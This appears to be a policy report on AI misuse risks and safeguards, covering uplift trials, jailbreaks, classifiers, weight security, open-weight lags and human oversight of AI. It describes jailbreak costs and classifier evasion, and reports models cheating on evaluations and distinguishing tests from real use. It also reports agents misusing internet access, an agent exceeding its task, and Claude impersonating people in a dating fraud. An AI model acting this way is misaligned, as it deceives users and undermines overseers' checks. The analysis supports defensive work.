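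That measure was completion of the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that AI made people worse.

With so few successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore makes a huge benefit unlikely but doesn't show whether there was a modest benefit or none.

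Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They calculated that a person with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from succeeding about a quarter less often with AI to succeeding more than two and a half times as often. It includes 1, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect.

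Although the interval includes 1, a benefit is more likely than not. The researchers' model gave an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. The estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. It also applies to a single task. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each step of a longer project would be wrong, since someone who succeeds at one step is more likely than average to succeed at the next. The researchers' estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32.

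The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It met the threshold when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, more people in the AI group got that far. AI seems to have helped beginners get started and get further, though it rarely got them to the end.

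The records of participants' activity suggest why. Models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences and materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and the AI group became less confident in AI over the eight weeks.

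*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a smaller study from the same month, tested people only on computer tasks. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with such a background did longer tasks that required programming. This design can show whether AI helps beginners find and use information, but not whether they could then do the laboratory work. No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best measurement of uplift is more than a year behind the models people use.

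### Do the tests understate or overstate the danger?

Anthropic describes its drone results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no ready-made software to build on and no person to help interpret the test flights. A real team could have all of these, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could have fixed many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. These are good reasons to think a person and a model together could write better software than the model did alone.

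The argument is weaker for real weapons because the simulator produced much simpler images than a real camera does, and the models didn't have to obtain parts, build a drone or keep it working. A human partner would improve the software without removing those problems. The score is therefore the minimum a team could do in the simulator, but a real drone running the same software could do worse. But some real drones have better cameras than the simulated one, or separate equipment for tracking the target, so parts of the test may have been harder than the real job.

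For hacking, the gap between simulation and reality is smaller because a simulated network runs much of the same software as a real one. A method that works in the simulation could also work on a company with the same weakness. The simulation mainly leaves out people. A typical run on Zero Energy would have given defenders about 15 hours to notice it, and nobody knows how many runs would have succeeded against a competent security team.

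The tests also limit the models, which makes the results understate how much AI could help an attacker. AISI caps how much text a model can read and write during a run, and found that models were still improving when they reached the cap on The Last Ones. A determined criminal could pay to go beyond that cap. AISI also thinks models could do better on Zero Energy with better supporting software or a human guiding them.

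Making tests safer can also make them less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls after agents used that access to act against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That seems right, but the safest tests may leave out some of the tools a real attacker would have.

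Models can also distort test results. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test could fail to reveal a dangerous ability. They also report that models exploit loopholes, which can make an ability look greater than it is. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating matters less if the loophole also exists outside the test. Real companies also have misconfigured routers, for example, and a thief could exploit them.

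The biology trial gave its participants help that a secret project would not have: a fully equipped laboratory, materials, safety training and work already split into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues say that their results can't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. A biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help a group with one trained member more than it helped these beginners. In 2025, some AI companies added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That caution was reasonable on the evidence they had, and the trial doesn't remove the reason for it.

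Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI in these tests. In a forecasting study that accompanied the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer than it did. One possible explanation, which two cases are not enough to establish, is that people underestimate how much a model can do when the whole job is software and overestimate how well written advice replaces hands-on practice.

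An uplift trial in hacking would help most here. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI agent or only ordinary tools, then have both groups attack a practice network with human defenders. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker, and Anthropic did not measure uplift in its drone tests either. A model broke into Zero Energy by itself, but without such a trial we can't say how much more damage it would let a skilled criminal do, or how often a beginner using it would get past human defenders.

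## How well access limits and safeguards keep AI from criminals

A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past the safeguards that AISI switched off for its Zero Energy test. The best safeguards now stop nearly every publicly known attack in the fields they cover. But protection varies greatly between suppliers, banned users often return, and most barriers stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. By most estimates from the second half of 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months.

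### Identity and regional checks

A supplier can refuse to serve someone at all. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries and tries to block users who connect from them. This probably deters casual users, though nobody has published a count of how many, and determined users get through. In all five of the biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, people had evaded its regional controls. These cases don't show that the controls usually fail, because they don't include people the controls stopped.

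Suppliers may know little even about customers who hide nothing. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos, after someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell which customers were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It fixed the flaw and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Checking customers' passports would have let it follow the order more precisely, but would not have shown what those customers planned to do.

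### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, which works fairly well when the danger is obvious. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software. It was less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. In one case of political surveillance in China, Claude refused a request at first and later complied, and in another it helped over many sessions without objecting.

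A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give forbidden answers. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a field, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried.

The institute found almost no connection between a model's general ability and how well it resisted attack. Differences in ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance. How much companies invested in building and testing defences seemed to matter much more.

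### Classifiers and their results

Some suppliers add classifiers because refusal training is unreliable. Anthropic described its main system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate many training examples. They trained one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer while the model writes it, so the system can cut off a dangerous answer partway.

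Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that this system refused 0.38% of real requests, or about 1 in 260, and needed 23% more computing power. They then built a version that needs less. In it, a very simple classifier checks the activity inside the model as the answer forms, which takes almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. If this classifier flags an exchange as suspicious, a stronger one checks the question and answer together. The first classifier doesn't refuse anything by itself, so it can be allowed many false alarms. It passed on about 5.5% of exchanges.

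Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break successive versions of its safeguards by getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused | Extra computing, with the older design as 100 |
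|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, with a smaller classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with the check inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly costs less. It is probably also more secure, but that is less certain because one flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version were no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions in detail. However, expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version before it, using automated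 tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% did not come from the new design. The final version refuses 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals must be correct. Honest biologists probably face more mistaken refusals than other users, since the simple classifier flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the stronger classifiers did.

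A successful jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks of the kind the older classifiers were vulnerable to, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%.

Testers outside the companies have also seen safeguards improve, though not for every subject. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed ten minutes to get forbidden biology answers from the first and more than seven hours to get them from the second. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the leader of AISI's attack team put the effort at about five hours for biology but ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Safeguards against hacking requests have since partly caught up. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring the team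 needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. These times are for specialists, and AISI expects beginners to need far longer.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four leading models in July 2026 with attacks drawn from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200. The results show that only two of the four companies had defended against known methods. Fable 5 may still be breakable, since the jailbreak that alarmed the US government had come to light only weeks before.

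In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its least protected model, because someone refused by one supplier can try another. This is true when the models are equally capable, but if the less protected model is also less capable, the safeguards on the better one still limit the help an attacker can get.

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly provided clerical help with data, study plans and writing. The classifiers didn't stop the research, but they seem to have kept the researcher from getting the most useful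 help. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and nobody outside the company has checked the conversations.

### Why blocking needs monitoring behind it

A low failure rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Cunningham and colleagues tested the simple classifier alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, and about 1.4% succeeded. If a safeguard lets 1 in 100 attempts succeed, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

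If the supplier closes the account after ten failed attempts, the attacker's chance of a success falls to about 10%. But an attacker who can open 30 accounts still gets 300 attempts, so the benefit of a ban depends on how hard it is for a banned user to open new accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, while a supplier that notices a new method can block it for everyone. One success may also give him only part of what he needs. The calculation is still a good reason not to treat "99% blocked" as safe.

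Anthropic's experience with a reseller shows how quickly a banned user can return. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter a mosquito-borne virus. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in places Anthropic doesn't serve. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and warned governments and other AI companies, but the operator had access again within days.

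Within weeks, he was developing his platform again, and Claude was helping to edit papers from the same virus project. The classifier had blocked the original request but did not catch this later help. The ban had delayed the operator by a few days. The investigation may have been more useful than the ban, because through it Anthropic and the authorities learned about research they would otherwise have missed.

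Monitoring can also catch harm that no single conversation reveals. A Chinese company advertised more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude to write messages from customers' matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and nearly every reply that Anthropic sampled stayed in character, so an investigator had to look at the whole business to see the fraud.

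To do that, the supplier needs records. Some business customers have agreements that the supplier won't keep their conversations, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. Anthropic argues that it can't offer its strongest biology functions safely without keeping some data. Keeping it would reduce customers' privacy and create a store of sensitive conversations that the supplier must protect.

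### Stronger functions for vetted users

Anthropic's other biology cases show why suppliers are turning to tiered access, which limits the most dangerous functions to users they have vetted. In about an hour, a customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude's classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more harmful.

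Two other researchers used Claude to design or alter toxins, mostly with medical aims. The classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was deliberate, because it had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new molecules that could become painkillers or poisons. A stricter classifier would have blocked medical research along with any weapons work, since the requests look alike. Anthropic concluded that it can offer such functions safely only if it knows who the user is and where they work.

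Anthropic already does something similar with hacking. It offers the public Fable 5 with safeguards, and offers Mythos without them to organisations it trusts. The record so far is encouraging. Anthropic found no malicious use of Mythos in the hacking cases it published, and the extortionists who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. But this record covers only a few months and relies on Anthropic's own monitoring, and a restricted model has few users who could misuse it.

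Vetting is weakest against people who deserve trust when they apply and betray it later. Peter Williams, the contractor's manager who sold exploits to a Russian broker, held the sort of job that would have got him through. Suppliers could reduce this problem by monitoring users after vetting them and giving each one only the functions their work requires. Vetting can also favour big, well-known institutions over a small laboratory or a hospital in a poor country.

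### Protecting the weights

Account checks and classifiers do not stop a thief who copies the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the laboratory could probably stop |
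|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of a report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. A laboratory that blocks most of them may still be vulnerable, because a thief needs only one.

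It is hard to say how secure the laboratories were in 2026 because they don't publish their security levels, as the speaker notes in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. He also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though he expected laboratories to confine weights increasingly to data centres. The developers who have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders are in effect promising SL3, but no published outside inspection appears to confirm that any of them has reached it.

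SL5 is further off. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, so a laboratory aiming for that level still had no settled list of requirements.

SL3 would be enough to stop criminals from stealing weights themselves, but a gang could also get weights that a state had stolen, much as the NSA's hacking tools reached other users after they leaked. Even someone who worries only about criminals therefore has a reason to want the higher security levels.

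Know-how is harder to protect than model weights. RAND noted in a later report that a laboratory can keep its weights in one secure place, while the techniques for building a model are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Stolen know-how would help rival laboratories and states more than gangs, which would still have to pay to train a model.

### When the weights are public

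People who run their own copy of an open-weight model avoid monitoring, bans and classifiers, though a company that hosts the model for others can still apply them. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove that training cheaply. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models hardly hindered its hacking tests, and Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

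A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform uses models on the service's own computers. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost his programming help, but the platform kept running.

One safeguard that might still work after a model is published is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI saw early evidence that this can reduce harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it was unclear how precisely it works. It seems better suited to biology, where some dangerous knowledge is specialised, than to hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills.

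Much therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers usually measure this by finding the earlier closed model that an open one matches and counting the time between their releases. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, does this for hacking. Raschka made a more general comparison on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

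| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

These estimates are close, given that they cover different models and tests, but the lag varies by skill. In Anthropic's drone tests, for example, Kimi K3 did far worse than Opus 5 at hitting a vehicle. An average can also hide a sudden jump. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

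The trend is also uncertain. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the gap then narrowed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could now widen to nine months. Chinese laboratories publish most of the leading open-weight models, and they were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to distill American models. If that is right, closed suppliers' safeguards against distillation also delay when criminals can download more capable models.

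AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", meaning time for defenders to prepare before a new ability becomes cheap and widely available. A few months is long enough to fix a known flaw in a program, but not to replace a hospital's old computers. The ability does become cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

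### The case for openness

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, from @IT, reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company asked closed frontier models for help. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead. Vetted access to a closed model might have worked as well, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

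Users of open-weight models also don't depend on a supplier's decisions. A supplier can change or withdraw a closed model, as Fable 5's users found in June, but it can't do that to a model users have already downloaded. AISI itself needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

Many businesses already use Chinese AI models. @IT cites an estimate that these models' share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a service offering many AI models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Later that month, the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Anthropic, which argues that such models lack guardrails and could help attackers, was not among the initial signatories. Both Nvidia and Anthropic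 have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The risk from releasing a model's weights depends on what people can already download. Publishing a model that is no better at hacking or biology than several open ones adds little to what criminals can do, and it may help honest users a lot. The argument for holding weights back is much stronger for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because its developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. Criminals may need more time to misuse a model for biology than for hacking, because a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill.

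### Locks on the weapons themselves

Makers can build a lock into equipment, a kind of protection that a model file lacks. The best-known example is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, after officials became worried about American weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. Later versions allow only a few wrong codes before the weapon disables itself. Designers bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so a thief who tampers with it should end up with a weapon that doesn't work.

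No thief is publicly known to have taken a weapon with such a lock, so confidence in the locks rests on engineering and secret tests rather than experience. The armed forces also resisted the locks. The US Navy long kept them off its submarines' missiles, partly because a crew cut off from its commanders might be unable to fire when ordered to.

Few conventional weapons can be disabled remotely. After Islamic State captured American-made vehicles and arms in Iraq in 2014, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed that makers build in a way to do this. Remote locking has worked on civilian machines. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely, though they could still have sold it for parts.

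Remote locks are hard to use in war because they depend on a radio link. If a drone works until it receives a signal to stop, a thief can keep using it whenever something blocks the signal. A drone that needs regular permission to keep working avoids this problem, but an enemy could disable it in the middle of a battle by jamming the radio. An enemy who broke into the control system could switch off a whole fleet. An army might reasonably accept that risk for equipment in storage or on loan to an ally, but not for drones at the front. Neither kind of lock would affect the hobby drones that Islamic State and the Mexican cartels bought and armed themselves.

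## What studies show about people who supervise machines

An AI system can make mistakes even if criminals never touch it, and the usual protection is a person who checks its decisions. In recent experiments, these supervisors let through about 8% to 61% of the errors they could have stopped, depending on the task and on who was checking.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action a system takes. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in to stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. The crew of an air-defence battery is in the loop if it must press a button for every launch, and on the loop if it only has a button that cancels one.

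The choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters most when the supervisor is inattentive and does nothing, because the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second. Requiring approval is therefore safer when a wrong action would be worse than a late one, though it gives no protection if the supervisor approves everything.

Supervisors can also show the opposite of automation bias, called algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

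### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

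In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

However, changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The results for the most knowledgeable people probably depend on a small group, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

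Kahn and colleagues later separated good changes from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the comparison group an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice.

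Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Usefully, the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public paid little attention to this.

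Automation bias could be worse on real duty than in this game. The AI in the game was wrong half the time, but an army would presumably field a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A supervisor who overrules a machine will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to see how much this matters. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The combination did better than people alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI,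 but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On the same bell curve assumption, their average result beat only about 36% of the results from the better of those two.

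AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between studies. But the two reviews cover almost entirely different experiments, so their shared conclusion is more credible.

These reviews don't establish that the better AI should work unsupervised. They measure average performance on tasks such as making decisions or writing, where one bad answer does limited harm. A supervisor who makes a thousand routine decisions slightly worse but prevents one disastrous air strike may well be worth having, and an average over ordinary tasks can't show that.

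Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. This is only a correlation, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. It still suggests giving supervisors their own task, such as checking a source the AI has not seen, rather than having them repeat its work.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is harder to supervise than an adviser because it does the work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

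Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't rely on supervisors to report when a task is beyond their ability.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. In a simulation, they supervised an assistant that took 18 actions over a day of emails and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For a second, an AI reviewer approved routine actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third set rules in advance for when the assistant could act, had to ask, or must never act.

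People who had to approve each action still allowed 40% of the seven extra ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. In the second group, an AI reviewer flagged all seven, but the people it alerted allowed 46% of them. People who set standing rules did worst, mainly because they usually chose "ask" and then said yes when asked. All three groups felt in control.

The 40% figure overstates how careless the supervisors were. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group allowed and many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. The comparison with standing rules is weaker evidence than a fully random trial would provide, because Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone.

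| Who supervised | What they should have stopped | Share they let through |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | Wrong AI advice about an aircraft | 8% |
| Young members of the public | Wrong AI advice about an aircraft | 18% |
| People approving every action | An agent's action beyond its task | 40% |
| People alerted by an AI reviewer | An agent's action beyond its task | 46% |
| People with standing rules | An agent's action beyond its task | 60% |
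| Programmers | A hidden defect in an agent's code | 61% |

The tasks are too different to rank the groups against each other. For example, the cadets had to check three features of an aircraft against a guide, while the programmers had to come up with their own test.

### Why most alarms can be false

When a system searches for something rare, most of its alarms may be wrong even if the system is very good. Suppose 10,000 ships pass through a strait and 10 carry contraband. A system flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 ships. Of its roughly 109 alarms, 9 are right, or about 1 in 12.

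This system classifies about 99% of ships correctly. An officer who hears that it is "99% accurate" could easily think an alarm is 99% likely to be right, when the chance of finding contraband is about 8%. If he approves every alarm, his navy boards 100 innocent ships.

Now suppose he spends an hour checking each of the 109 alarms, which takes nearly three working weeks. If his check clears 90% of the innocent ships and wrongly clears 10% of the smugglers, about 18 ships remain, of which 8 are smuggling. He has prevented 90 mistaken boardings, but more than half of the remaining boardings would still be mistakes.

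He can achieve even this result only if he has separate information, such as the port's loading records. If he has only the same blurred photograph as the system, he will probably make many of the same mistakes. He also can't catch the tenth smuggler by reviewing alarms, because the system didn't flag that ship. To find it, he would have to inspect some of the ships the system had passed.

### The Chinese ship

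In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a faulty intelligence report. CNN reported this on 18 September, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst also used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

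Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot that had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The other news accounts repeat CNN's report, so they don't confirm it.

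If the account is right, human supervision both failed and succeeded. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and commanders began to act on it. But the AI could not order a boarding itself, and the time people took to prepare one gave officials a chance to find the mistake.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other, so commanders had no obvious reason to doubt it. A label on the chatbot's conclusion and a link to the original intelligence would have helped them. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said the US government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output.

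### AI-recommended targets in Gaza

The best-known reports of hurried review come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb, and one called Lavender to list men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers and shared it with The Guardian. According to these reports, Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

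The officers also said that the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list and finding it 90% accurate. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 men who did not belong on it. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years of full-time work.

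The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its rules and of international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

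Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. Giving analysts more time would help if they were rushing. But even a careful analyst who followed orders might have approved the same targets if commanders had accepted a known rate of error. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a target could help settle the dispute, but the military has not published them.

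### What helps supervisors catch errors

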